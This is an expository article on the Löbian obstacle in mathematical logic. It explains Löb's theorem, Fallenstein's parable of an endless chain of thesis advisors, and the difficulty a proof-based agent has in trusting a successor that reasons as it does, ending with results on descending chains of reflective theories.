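# Fallenstein's parable of the thesis advisor's theorem and the Löbian obstacle

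## Why a proof-based agent cannot trust an equal

The Löbian obstacle is a problem in mathematical logic and the theory of rational agents. An agent that acts only on what it can formally prove cannot, in general, rely on the conclusions of another agent that reasons by exactly the same rules, even after checking that it does. The problem is named after the logician Martin Löb, whose 1955 theorem causes it.

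Suppose an agent does its mathematics in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal axioms for the natural numbers. It inspects an automated theorem prover and establishes that the prover also works in PA and displays a statement only after completing a formal proof of it. The prover then displays a lemma the agent needs. The agent can now prove, in PA, that a PA proof of the lemma exists. It still cannot use the lemma, because in PA the lemma does not follow from the fact that a proof of it exists.

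Benja Fallenstein's post *Naturalistic trust among AIs* opens with this case. It appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2013, on the first day of a workshop on reflection in logic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Its subtitle is "The parable of the thesis advisor's theorem". In the parable, mathematicians each take a theorem on the word of the one before, and Fallenstein uses this to try to explain why the agent's refusal might be reasonable.

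### Provability, truth and soundness

A formal proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Kurt Gödel showed how to code formulas and lists of formulas as numbers. With this coding, "the number p codes a proof of A in the system T" is a statement of arithmetic, and so is "some number codes a proof of A in T", which is written Prov_T(A). The coding lets PA, whose axioms are only about numbers, prove theorems about what PA proves.

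A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if it proves only truths about the ordinary natural numbers. Soundness asks for more. Add to PA the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the result is still consistent (provided PA is), though it proves a falsehood from the first line. Arithmetic has no single sentence for "everything T proves is true", so logicians express the soundness of T by a schema, an infinite family of sentences with one member for each sentence A:

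Prov_T(A) → A

In words: if T proves A, then A. This is the soundness schema for T.

It is easy to confuse three claims about PA here, and some readers did so in the discussion under Fallenstein's post.

- *If PA proves A, then PA proves Prov_PA(A).* This is true. A finished proof is a finite object, checking it is a mechanical computation, and PA can reproduce any finished computation.
- *If PA proves Prov_PA(A), then PA proves A.* This is also true, but the argument for it runs outside PA. We believe that PA is sound, so if PA proves that a proof of A exists, one does exist.
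- *PA proves the implication Prov_PA(A) → A.* This is false in general. PA proves the implication only for those sentences A that it proves anyway.

The agent in front of the display needs the implication as a theorem of its own system. It has Prov_PA(lemma). To derive the lemma from that by ordinary logic, it would have to prove "if PA proves the lemma, then the lemma", an instance of the soundness schema for PA. An onlooker who believes PA is sound can predict that the agent would find a proof if it searched long enough, but the agent cannot turn that prediction into a theorem.

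PA fails to prove even some trivial members of the schema. For example, PA does not prove that 3 × 5 = 35, so the sentence "if PA proves that 3 × 5 = 35, then 3 × 5 = 35" is true because its first half is false. Yet PA does not prove this sentence either. This limitation becomes a problem when 3 × 5 = 35 is replaced by a conjecture whose truth the agent would like to learn from somebody else.

The mathematician Nik Weaver, who took part in the workshop, gave the same problem a practical form in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013). He imagines a machine M that may perform a certain action once it has proved a certain sentence. M builds an assistant to search for proofs and programs it to reason in M's own system. When the assistant reports that it has found a proof, M cannot act on the report. It can only fetch the formal proof and check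 it line by line, although it already knows that the proof will pass. M lacks *naturalistic trust*, the ability to treat a result as its own when it comes from an outside system that reasons the same way.

In this story the remedy is merely tedious. Weaver adds a case in which M proves, quite briefly, that a proof of the licensing sentence exists, while the proof itself is astronomically long. No assistant is involved, and M is stuck all the same. It cannot rely even on its own system's verdict unless it has the proof in hand. (Weaver also considered relaxing M's rule so that a proof of provability would license action too, an idea that matters a good deal to the parable.)

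### Löb's theorem

The fact that blocks the agent is this:

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves Prov_PA(A) → A, then PA proves A.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability and shown that PA does not prove it. Henkin asked about sentences equivalent to their own *provability*. Löb showed that PA proves every such sentence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* recounts, and his reasoning covers far more than Henkin's case.

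The proof needs three facts about provability, known as the Löb conditions. Prov is short for Prov_PA here.

- **C1.** If PA proves A, then PA proves Prov(A).
- **C2.** PA proves Prov(A → B) → (Prov(A) → Prov(B)). If an implication and its first half are both provable, so is its second half.
- **C3.** PA proves Prov(A) → Prov(Prov(A)). This is C1 again, now as a theorem inside PA.

It also needs Gödel's diagonal lemma, which gives, for any property that arithmetic can express, a sentence provably equivalent to the claim that it has that property. For the property "if PA proves it, then A", the lemma gives a sentence L, called the Löb sentence, that is provably equivalent to Prov(L) → A.

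Now assume that PA proves Prov(A) → A. Each line below is then a theorem of PA.

1. L ↔ (Prov(L) → A). The diagonal lemma.
2. L → (Prov(L) → A). One half of line 1.
3. Prov(L → (Prov(L) → A)). From line 2 by C1.
4. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L) → A). From line 3 by C2.
5. Prov(L) → (Prov(Prov(L)) → Prov(A)). From line 4 by C2 once more.
6. Prov(L) → Prov(Prov(L)). This is C3.
7. Prov(L) → Prov(A). From lines 5 and 6.
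8. Prov(L) → A. From line 7 and the assumption.
9. L. Line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1, so L follows.
10. Prov(L). From line 9 by C1.
11. A. From lines 8 and 10.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any sentence A, true or false. The assumption comes in only at line 8, where it turns "if L is provable, then A is provable" into "if L is provable, then A", which is L itself.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where A is 0 = 1. Since PA refutes 0 = 1, the implication Prov(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent to "PA does not prove 0 = 1", which is the statement that PA is consistent. If PA proved this implication, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, let alone its soundness.

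Using a stronger system than PA does not help, though one reader of Fallenstein's post concluded that a serious agent should have one. The proof uses nothing about PA except the three conditions and the diagonal lemma, and any consistent extension of PA with a mechanically checkable list of axioms satisfies them for its own provability predicate. An agent that uses a stronger theory can trust proofs in PA, but still cannot trust proofs in the theory it uses.

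The argument also applies outside arithmetic. Most textbook logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions if "PA proves" is replaced with "the agent knows" or "the agent believes" and sentences can refer to themselves. Many also include the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines several standard systems, including the ones that game theorists and computer scientists commonly use to model agents, and finds that each becomes inconsistent once it allows self-referential sentences. PA avoids this inconsistency only because it lacks the soundness schema that the agent wants.

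### A parent that must approve its offspring

An agent that cannot use a stranger's lemma loses some convenience, but the same limitation is more serious if the agent wants to build a successor or rewrite its own code. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in this setting in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent "tiling" if its decision rule approves building a successor of nearly the same design, which can approve another, and so on without end, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

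A proof-based agent takes an action b only if it has proved b → G, meaning that if the agent does b, its goal G is achieved. Suppose a parent agent A1, which reasons in a theory T1, is considering whether to build an offspring A0, which will follow the same rule but reason in a theory T0. Building A0 is itself an action, so A1 needs a proof in T1 that building A0 achieves G.

If A1 could verify A0 by working out everything A0 will do and checking each action, A0 would add nothing to A1's abilities. Yudkowsky, in *Vingean reflection*, illustrates the point with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers did not know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, and this justified their more abstract belief that its moves would tend towards winning. Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about a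 successor whose particular decisions one cannot predict. In the formal work, the parent may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, in sentences of the form "for every action b that A0 takes, ...".

Under that rule A1's argument has to go as follows.

1. From A0's source code, T1 proves that for every action b, if A0 does b, then Prov_T0(b → G). A0 acts only on proofs, and A1 can see this in the code.
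2. For every b, if T0 proves b → G, then b → G is true.
3. So for every b, if A0 does b, then G. If A0 is sure to do something, then building A0 achieves G.

The problem is in line 2, which consists of instances of the soundness schema for T0, one for each action open to A0. A1 must prove these instances in T1. If the two agents are equals, T1 and T0 are the same theory, so T0 must prove them too. By Löb's theorem, T0 would then prove b → G for every action b, including the foolish ones, and A0 would be permitted to take any of them.

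Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, reach the same conclusion with a less restrictive agent. It takes a default action unless an untrusted component, the suggester, supplies a proof in T that some other action has at least as much expected utility. A human designer can easily justify this rule, because the agent either takes the default or does something provably no worse, and what T proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to approve a successor of the same design by the same argument. But the argument relies on the soundness of T, which the agent cannot prove in T. If it could, Löb's theorem would yield a proof that *every* action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make the default the worst policy available.

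The stranger's display and the unborn offspring pose the same logical problem, but the offspring's case is harder in practice. M could ask its assistant for the proof and check it, whereas A1 must decide whether to trust all of A0's future output before A0 has found any proofs.

A1 can build an offspring that uses a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, start from ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, and call it T0. T1 is T0 together with the soundness schema for T0, T2 is T1 together with the schema for T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, because line 2 of the argument is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0, which has no soundness schema for any theory in the sequence, so it cannot approve an eighth rewrite by this argument. An agent that starts at T1000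 reaches the same point after a thousand rewrites.

The offspring's theory is also weaker than its parent's. T1 proves that T0 is consistent, since consistency is one member of the soundness schema, but T0 does not. A parent cannot avoid this loss by choosing an offspring whose theory provably includes its own. Any contradiction in the parent's theory would then be a contradiction in the offspring's, so by proving the offspring's theory consistent the parent would prove its own theory consistent, which only an inconsistent theory does. Each generation must therefore give up something its parent could prove. An agent that rewrites itself in order to improve should not lose strength with each rewrite, and much of the later work looks for a way to keep that strength constant.

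### Whether the obstacle matters outside formal logic

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did not claim that this difficulty will block AI, and the later papers make equally limited claims. Fallenstein and Soares say it is unrealistic to suppose that an agent reasons about its environment in formal logic. They defend using formal logic because it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, such as a successor's, and because an agent wanting very high confidence in a rewrite would probably use some form of it. In MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced their survey of the field, they called it unlikely that real agents would act entirely on formal proofs, but still considered proofs the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available.

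Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs might avoid Löb's theorem in the strict sense, and with it one proof that trust between equals is impossible. But it does not supply an agent that can justifiably reason "my successor thinks as I do, and I am sound, so my successor is sound". A commenter on Fallenstein's post pointed out that any actual theorem prover has some small chance of error, and asked whether this alone would make the problem disappear. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but add that he did not show that such agents tile. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* reports that many of the Gödelian difficulties carry over to early probabilistic logics with little change.

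## The parable and the regress it exposes

Fallenstein wrote the parable in response to Weaver's suggestion to leave the agent's logic alone and change only which sentences permit the agent to act once it has proved them.

### Weaver's layered rule

In *Naturalistic trust among AIs* the agent starts out with a strict rule. It may take an action X only after proving safe(X), the sentence that X is safe (that it does not blow up the planet, for instance). Under Weaver's relaxed rule, the agent may take X once it has proved any one of these in PA:

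- safe(X)
- Prov(safe(X))
- Prov(Prov(safe(X)))

and so on, with any finite number of layers. Prov is again short for Prov_PA. Prov^n(A) stands for A with n layers of Prov in front of it, so Prov^0(A) is just A.

Suppose the theorem prover displays the lemma A, and the agent has worked out that X is safe if A is true. The agent can now prove each of the following in PA.

1. A → safe(X). The agent found this proof itself.
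2. Prov(A → safe(X)). From line 1 by C1.
3. Prov(A). The agent has established that the prover displays only what it has proved in PA.
4. Prov(safe(X)). From lines 2 and 3 by C2.

Line 4 is a licence, so the agent takes X without having to prove A. If the prover reports only that it has proved Prov(A), the same steps with one more layer of Prov end in Prov(Prov(safe(X))), which is also a licence.

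Anyone who believes that PA is sound can accept this rule, because soundness lets them remove the layers one at a time, however many there are. The relaxed rule therefore permits exactly the actions that PA can prove safe, as the strict rule did, but the agent can sometimes act much sooner. Weaver's machine M was stuck because the proof it needed was astronomically long, but it can act under the relaxed rule.

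### The missing number

Fallenstein and Yudkowsky had the same doubt when they heard the proposal. An agent that follows the relaxed rule in effect trusts A whenever it has proved Prov^n(A) for some n. A prover that reasons the same way would display A after proving A, Prov(A), Prov(Prov(A)) and so on, and the display does not show which it proved. From the display, the agent can prove only that Prov^n(A) holds for *some* n, and therefore that Prov^n(safe(X)) holds for some n. But the relaxed rule lets it act only if it proves Prov^n(safe(X)) for a specific n. The agent could act if the prover displayed n next to A. Without n, it cannot act, just as under the strict rule, even though the prover reasons exactly as it does.

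Logicians have studied the sentence "for some n of at least 1, Prov^n(A)", written Fast(A) here, under the name *fast provability*. Visser and Zoethout (2018), in *Provability Logic and the Completeness Principle*, show how to write it in arithmetic, where n has to be a variable and one therefore cannot simply write Prov out n times. They prove that if a theory like PA is sound, Fast(A) is true exactly when A is provable, so from outside PA, leaving n unspecified makes no difference.

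PA can put an upper bound on n, the number of layers of Prov, only for sentences that it already proves. Suppose PA could prove Fast(A) → Prov^k(A) for some fixed k, which would give the agent a definite number to work with. Since Prov^(k+1)(A) implies Fast(A), PA would also prove Prov(Prov^k(A)) → Prov^k(A). By Löb's theorem PA would then prove Prov^k(A), and since PA is sound, it would prove A.

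An obvious repair, adding Fast(safe(X)) to the list of licences, fails if a prover uses the longer list and again does not show which item applied. It may have displayed A because it proved Fast(A), so the agent can conclude only Prov(Fast(A)). To act, the agent needs Fast(A), and by Löb's theorem PA proves Prov(Fast(A)) → Fast(A) only if it proves Fast(A) outright. The designer can also add Prov(Fast(safe(X))), then the same sentence with two layers of Prov, then three, and after all of those a sentence saying that some number of layers will do, but each addition creates a prover whose display the agent cannot use. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had already listed an attempt of this kind among the failures in their paper on tiling agents.

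Weaver also thought the simple rule was insufficient, because an agent might prove "safe(X), or safe(X) is provable" without being able to prove either half. The hidden number presents the same difficulty, but with infinitely many alternatives instead of two.

### The endless line of advisors

Fallenstein's parable is meant to show that the agent may be right to refuse a display without a number.

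Someone asks a young mathematician about a problem and learns that it follows easily from a surprising theorem in a field called cohistonomical tomolopy. When asked how the theorem is proved, the mathematician says she has it from her thesis advisor. She has made sure that her advisor reasons in exactly the same formal system as she does and states a theorem only after checking the proof, so she considers herself bound to accept it. Her advisor's proof was that she had heard the theorem from her own advisor. In the story, history has no beginning, and the line of advisors goes back forever. Each of them did nothing except check that the previous one used the same system. The questioner objects that nobody has ever proved the theorem. The mathematician is baffled, because she thinks infinitely many people have proved it, each with a slightly different proof that cites a different advisor.

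Each advisor in this line has the trust that the agent in front of the display lacked. Each knows that the previous advisor is careful and uses the same system. The fault is visible only in the line as a whole, so no advisor can find it by checking the one before.

Fallenstein's moral is that a person may accept a theorem on the word of an equal, who may have accepted it on the word of another, but only finitely many links may separate the last believer from someone who did the proof. A satisfactory solution to the Löbian obstacle should therefore contain some quantity that decreases with each step back along the chain and reaches zero at someone who has done the proof. In the sequence T7, T6, T5 and so on, that quantity is the strength of the theory. Fallenstein thought that in any sound system the advisors' theories would have to weaken in this way until the chain ended, but did not have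 a formal proof.

Weaver's rule offers a different quantity, the number of layers. In the post's example, one prover displays A together with the number 1584, and a second prover accepts A because of that display. The second prover knows that Prov^1584(A) has a proof, which is Prov^1585(A), so it may display A only with 1585 or a higher number. A third prover that relies on the second must show at least 1586. Going backwards, the number falls by at least one at each step, so from a display of 1585 one reaches the prover that did the work after at most 1585 steps. An endless line of advisors is impossible under this rule, because no advisor could truthfully name a number. (Weaver notes a similar price for a rule that he leaves out of his own, more elaborate system: each use of it in a proof costs one extra layer.)

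"Did the work" needs a qualification that the post leaves out. A prover can establish Prov(A) by its own reasoning, without seeing any display or writing out a proof of A. It would then show the number 1, and nobody before it in the chain would have proved A. The number guarantees that the chain ends in somebody's own mathematical argument. If PA is sound, it follows that A is a theorem.

Fallenstein likes that the scheme keeps mathematical strength constant along the chain. The prover that displays 1585 and the prover that displays 0 both reason in PA, so both can prove the same sentences. The number records how far the news has travelled, and an agent can keep that record without giving up any axioms.

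### The story as a proof

Fallenstein says the story could be translated into a formal proof that a system that trusts itself is inconsistent, but does not write out the proof. Here is one reconstruction.

Let T be PA with an extra rule that allows inferring A from Prov_T(A). This rule formalizes the young mathematician's practice of asserting A once she has established that someone using her own system has proved A. The diagonal lemma lets the rule refer to its own system without a circular definition, by supplying a formula Prov_T that describes proofs using the rule itself.

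Take any sentence A.

1. PA proves: if Prov_PA(Prov_T(A)), then Prov_T(Prov_T(A)). Every proof in PA is also a proof in T.
2. PA proves: if Prov_T(Prov_T(A)), then Prov_T(A). Given a proof in T that ends with Prov_T(A), one more line, by the extra rule, gives A.
3. PA therefore proves: if Prov_PA(Prov_T(A)), then Prov_T(A).
4. By Löb's theorem, applied to the sentence Prov_T(A), PA proves Prov_T(A).
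5. T contains PA, so T also proves Prov_T(A). One use of the extra rule gives A.

The argument works for any sentence A, so T proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. An agent reasoning in T would find a proof of safe(X) for every action X it considered. Line 2 is the step the advisors take, from having proved that an equal has a proof to having a proof of their own, and Löb's theorem takes the place of the parable's infinite past.

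The effect of the extra rule depends on its subscript, which names the system whose proofs the rule covers. The rule "from Prov_PA(A), infer A" covers only proofs in plain PA, which don't use the rule itself. Rohit Parikh studied this rule in 1971. Henk and Pakhomov (2016) recount in *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* that it makes some proofs much shorter but adds no theorems to PA, and that PA cannot verify that it adds none. Weaver's layered licences amount to the same thing, since each use of Parikh's rule removes one layer. An agent may therefore safely act on proofs about what PA proves, but not on proofs about what is provable in every system that includes such a rule for its own proofs.

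Fallenstein's own example of a system that trusts itself is PA*, which appears at the end of *Naturalistic trust among AIs*. PA* consists of PA together with all axioms of the form "if PA* proves A, then A". Löb's theorem for PA* turns each of these axioms into a proof of A, so PA* proves every sentence, even more quickly than T does. T seems weaker because it has no general statement that its theorems are true, only a rule for moving from one proved sentence to another. Such a rule is indeed weaker when the trusted system is plain PA, since the soundness schema for PA yields a new theorem, that PA is consistent, while Parikh's rule yields none. But when a system trusts itself, theaxioms and the rule both prove everything.

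In one branch of logic, an endless deferral counts as a proof. □A means "A is provable". The modal logic K4 has rules for □ that correspond to C1, C2 and C3, and Gödel–Löb logic adds Löb's theorem. Shamkanov (2014), in *Circular Proofs for Gödel-Löb Logic*, showed that allowing circular proofs in K4 gives Gödel–Löb logic without adding Löb's theorem as an axiom. In a circular proof, a branch may stop at an unproved statement if the same statement occurs lower on that branch. Allowing infinitely long branches gives the same logic. Iemhoff (2021), in *Reasoning in circles*, reproved the result for circular proofs without using infinite ones.

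The circular proof of Löb's theorem starts from the premise □(□A → A), meaning that the system proves its own soundness for A, and its goal is □A. By a rule of K4, it is enough to derive A from the premise together with the implication □A → A. Getting A from that implication requires □A, which was the original goal, so the proof ends by referring back to its start. Unrolling this circle gives an infinite branch in which each claim that A is provable depends on another claim that A is provable, just as each advisor relies on the one before.

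Shamkanov's theorem guarantees that the young mathematician's reasoning is valid. If her system proves that whatever an equal proves about the theorem is true, then her system does prove the theorem. Her mistake is in the premise. A sound system cannot prove such an implication for a false sentence, and a system that proves it for every sentence proves every sentence.

### Does the story need an infinite past?

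Fallenstein expected Yudkowsky to object that the problem arises only in infinitely large worlds, which cause other problems, such as expected utilities that may not add up to a definite value. Fallenstein replies that our world is probably finite, but ordinary mathematics can still describe infinite worlds of this kind, and PA or ZFC can formalise the description. An agent whose logic is strong enough for ordinary mathematics can therefore reason about the endless line of advisors whether or not it exists. If the agent's rules of trust would lead the advisors to accept 0 = 1, the agent can use their story to prove 0 = 1.

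The reply succeeds, and the derivation for T makes it stronger than it looks in the post. The derivation is a finite proof that doesn't refer to time, people or an infinite world, so an agent using T in a small room with one other machine could write it down.

A commenter on the post was willing to accept the mathematician's conclusion because, in an infinite history, somebody would have noticed if the theorem were false. The reply was that the advisors stand for formal algorithms, which cannot step outside their system to question a result. They would also have had nothing to notice, since every check they perform succeeds. Another commenter observed that the regress needs only one reasoner. An AI might accept a statement on Saturday because it remembers knowing it on Friday, when it accepted it because it remembered knowing it on Thursday, and so on back.

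A third commenter remarked that a designer can build a reasoner to treat the output of certain other reasoners as valid. This works if the reasoner adopts a statement only when it sees one of them produce it, and if the first reasoner in the line was trustworthy. T describes what goes wrong when the others are of the reasoner's own kind and it may also adopt a statement after proving that they can prove it, without seeing them do so. A reasoner that plans ahead has reason to do this, because the machines it is thinking about may not exist yet.

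### From advisors to successors

The most useful objection in the discussion is that the line of advisors could have a beginning. Suppose the first advisor states only what she has proved in some fixed formal system, and every later mathematician trusts the previous one by axiom. Then the theorem has a proof, the trust is justified, and the line can grow forever.

This solves the problem in the story. Formally, the mathematicians move up the sequence T0, T1, T2 and so on, starting from PA instead of ZFC, and there is no limit on the number of generations. The commenter who proposed this solution also saw that it does not help the agents in the tiling problem, because those agents have to trust their successors.

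In the parable, the student trusts someone who came before her and whose work is already finished. An agent that builds an offspring has to approve conclusions that the offspring has not yet reached. The logic is the same in both cases, since somebody relies on an equal, who relies on an equal in turn. But whoever does the trusting must have the stronger theory, so theories get stronger with each generation of mathematicians and weaker with each generation of agents, until the agents' strength runs out.

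Weaver's number likewise works differently for agents than for mathematicians. A new mathematician who hears of A with the number 1585 can pass it on with 1586, and there is always a next number. A parent agent has no display to read, so to approve its offspring by the layered rule, it must know in advance a ceiling on the number of layers the offspring will use, and allow itself at least one more. The offspring needs a lower ceiling for its own offspring. An agent that begins with 1585 therefore has a long but finite line of descendants, all reasoning in PA at full strength.

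The change of direction also weakens the complaint about infinite worlds. An endless line of advisors requires a past without a beginning, which hardly anyone believes in, whereas the line of successors can be endless as long as each agent is free to build another. People who design a self-improving agent without fixing the number of improvements beforehand usually hope for this.

The commenter suspected that the difficulty with successors might be specific to MIRI's framework and not apply to computational agents in general, and proposed describing agents as programs instead. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide in every case whether two programs behave alike, but a program can use a cautious test that recognises some of its equivalents, and trust those. Such a test helps an agent tell whether another program will act as it would. But the agent in front of the display has already established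 that the prover reasons as it does. It cannot prove that this kind of reasoning, its own included, leads only to true conclusions, and it would have the same problem in front of an exact copy of itself.

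## Can a chain of trust go on for ever?

In *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, Fallenstein conjectured that a chain of sound systems must end if each relies on the next. The conjecture is true for some kinds of reliance and false for others, depending on how much each system proves about the next.

A descending chain is an infinite sequence of theories T_0, T_1, T_2, ... in which each theory proves that the next is trustworthy in some stated sense. The numbering runs in the opposite direction from that of the sequence built up from ZFC. T_0 belongs to the young mathematician or the parent agent, and T_1 to her advisor or the agent's offspring. Each theory contains enough arithmetic for reasoning about proofs, usually all of PA. Prov_n(A) is short for "T_n proves A".

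### The button that nobody presses

Suppose first that each theory proves the whole soundness schema for the next, so that T_n proves Prov_(n+1)(A) → A for every sentence A. Marcello Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that every theory in such a chain is unsound. Yudkowsky wrote up their proof in December 2013 under the name "procrastination paradox".

Imagine an endless line of agents, one for each day, and a button that somebody ought to press. One press on any day is enough. Agent n reasons in T_n and presses the button unless T_n proves that some later agent will press it. Write Later(n) for the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". The diagonal lemma turns the rule into a formula of arithmetic:

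Press(n) ↔ not Prov_n(Later(n))

The following argument can be carried out in T_n.

1. Agent n+1 either presses the button or does not.
2. If it presses, Later(n) is true.
3. If it does not press, then by its rule Prov_(n+1)(Later(n+1)).
4. By the soundness schema for T_(n+1), Later(n+1) is then true, and so is Later(n).
5. Later(n) is therefore true in either case.

So each theory T_n in the chain proves Later(n). Every agent has a proof that some later agent will press, so by the rule nobody ever does. Later(n) is therefore false for every n, so each theory has proved a false statement.

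The button press always lies further in the future, just as the advisors' proof in the parable always lay further in the past. The forum user jessicata called this "infinite buck-passing" and suggested that one could probably prove good behaviour for agents whose goals discount the future. In the story, a press on day one million is worth as much as a press today, so the agents lose nothing by waiting another day. Discounting would give them a reason to hurry, but it would not make their theories sound, because the theorem does not depend on their goals.

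The proof requires writing down the formula Press, which contains Prov_n with n as a variable, so arithmetic must be able to define the whole chain. In the online discussion of the workshop's results, a commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's note didn't state this assumption, and Fallenstein agreed. The commenter added that an AI could only use a chain that meets the assumption anyway, because the AI has to be able to compute the chain's theories.

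The same commenter doubted that a computable chain could be useful, because T_0 already contains everything the later theories prove. Fallenstein agreed that it does, since if T_(n+1) proves A, T_n can verify this and use the soundness schema to derive A. But T_0 plus the statement that T_0 is consistent is stronger than T_0, so by the commenter's reasoning nobody should use T_0 or any other sound theory. And a parent that reasons in T_0 needs T_1 for its offspring, because it cannot approve offspring that use T_0.

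### Chains with a condition attached

An unsound theory may still be consistent, so the button theorem leaves open whether consistent chains of this kind exist. In the obvious candidate, each T_n is PA plus the soundness schema for T_(n+1). Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called such a family a waterfall. The diagonal lemma can define all the theories at once, so the definition isn't circular even though each theory refers to the next and there is no last one.

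The unconditional waterfall is inconsistent. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* gives a proof, by Will Sawin with contributions from Fallenstein, that a recursive definition of this sort has only one solution, up to provable equivalence. Letting every T_n prove everything gives a solution, because PA can verify that T_(n+1) proves 0 = 1, and the soundness axiom in T_n then yields 0 = 1 in T_n too. Since no other solution exists, every unconditional waterfall proves 0 = 1. The uniqueness proof uses Löb's theorem, and Stiennon shows that Löb's theorem also follows from the uniqueness result.

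Herreshoff's waterfall avoids the inconsistency by attaching a condition. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. T_n is PA together with all sentences of the form

ψ(n) → (Prov_(n+1)(A) → A)

For any particular n, a finite computation in PA can check ψ(n), and if ZF is consistent the check always succeeds. So each T_n proves the full soundness schema for T_(n+1), just as in the unconditional waterfall.

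To show that these theories are consistent, we reason in ZF and suppose that ZF is *inconsistent*. Then some number n is the first to encode a contradiction. PA can verify that ψ(n) is false, so the extra axioms of T_n add nothing to PA. Counting back from T_n to T_0, each theory adds the soundness schema for the one after it, as in the sequence built up from ZFC, and ZF proves all of these theories consistent. ZF therefore proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T_0 is consistent", or equivalently "if T_0 is inconsistent, then ZF is consistent". If T_0 really were inconsistent, ZF could verify the contradiction and would then prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So T_0 is consistent if ZF is, and so are the later theories, whose theorems T_0 includes.

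By the button theorem, each of these theories must still prove a false sentence. One such sentence is "ZF is inconsistent", called I here. Let χ be the sentence "every T_n proves I". The following argument is carried out in PA and assumes that PA proves χ.

1. Every T_n includes PA, so every T_n proves χ, and in particular Prov_(n+1)(I).
2. T_n has the axiom ψ(n) → (Prov_(n+1)(I) → I), so it proves ψ(n) → I.
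3. If ψ(n) is false, then n encodes a contradiction in ZF and I is true. T_n proves this too.
4. So T_n proves I, whatever n is. That is χ.

PA has now proved Prov_PA(χ) → χ. By Löb's theorem it proves χ, and since PA is sound, every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent.

T_0 thus proves, for each particular number, that it does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and also proves that some number does. No contradiction follows, because T_0 describes a chain that reaches PA after a number of steps that T_0 cannot specify. The false theorem that ZF is inconsistent could still do harm. An agent that uses T_0 and wants the button pressed could leave the job to a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and presses the button when it finds one, because T_0 proves that this plan works.

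Logicians knew of such chains long before the workshop. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, contrasted them with the familiar ascending sequences, in which a mathematician starts from accepted axioms and keeps reflecting. Descending hierarchies, Visser wrote, "rest on presumption": in T_0 we claim to know that T_1 is reliable, in T_1 we claim the same of T_2, and so on, without ever reaching a foundation. Each of Visser's theories is consistent and proves every instance of soundness for the next. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) gives a version of the proof that uses nearly the same device as Herreshoff's: the soundness axioms apply only as long as no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF.

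### Proving only that the next theory is consistent

Sound chains do exist if each theory proves less about the next. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one found with Paul Christiano around the time of the same workshop. Con(T) stands for "T proves no contradiction", and ψ(n) is as before, but with ZFC in place of ZF. T_n is PA plus a single axiom:

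ψ(n) → Con(T_(n+1))

PA again verifies ψ(n) for each particular n, so T_n proves Con(T_(n+1)). The proof that the theories are consistent also carries over. If ZFC were inconsistent, some T_n would be equivalent to PA, T_(n−1) to PA + Con(PA), T_(n−2) to PA + Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent.

Here consistency is enough for soundness. The only axiom T_n adds to PA is that T_(n+1) is consistent if ψ(n) holds. Since T_(n+1) is consistent, this axiom is true, and a theory whose axioms are all true proves only truths. The argument fails for Herreshoff's chain, where the added axioms are true only if the theorems of T_(n+1) are true, which does not follow from its consistency.

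So if a proof of consistency counts as trust, Fallenstein's own construction refutes the conjecture that the chain must end. The conjecture is still right that the theories get weaker at every step, since T_n proves everything that T_(n+1) proves and also proves Con(T_(n+1)), but they never reach a weakest one.

The loss may be tolerable. Logicians often measure a theory by its proof-theoretic ordinal, roughly the length of the longest transfinite induction that it can justify. An infinite sequence of ordinals cannot keep falling, so from some point on all the theories in the chain have the same ordinal. An agent that starts at that point could have an endless line of successors of equal strength by this measure. Fallenstein conjectured that the theories share PA's ordinal from the start, but had not had time to check.

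This approach restricts the goals an agent can have. A parent needs the soundness schema for the sentences b → G, but from the consistency of the offspring's theory it can prove the schema only for sentences of the form "every number x has property P", where a finite computation can check each case. If a sentence of this form is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can prove that the counterexample is one. If a theory that includes PA also proved the sentence, it would be inconsistent. So a consistent theory that includes PA proves no false sentence of this form.

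"Do not destroy the world" fits the form if the world is computable, because it means that the world still exists at every time t. The action b must also be something a finite computation can check. A goal with a fixed deadline fits too, since a finite computation settles it. "Press the button some day" does not fit. If it is false, no single day refutes it, and a consistent theory may prove it anyway, as Herreshoff's theories prove that a search for a contradiction in ZF will succeed.

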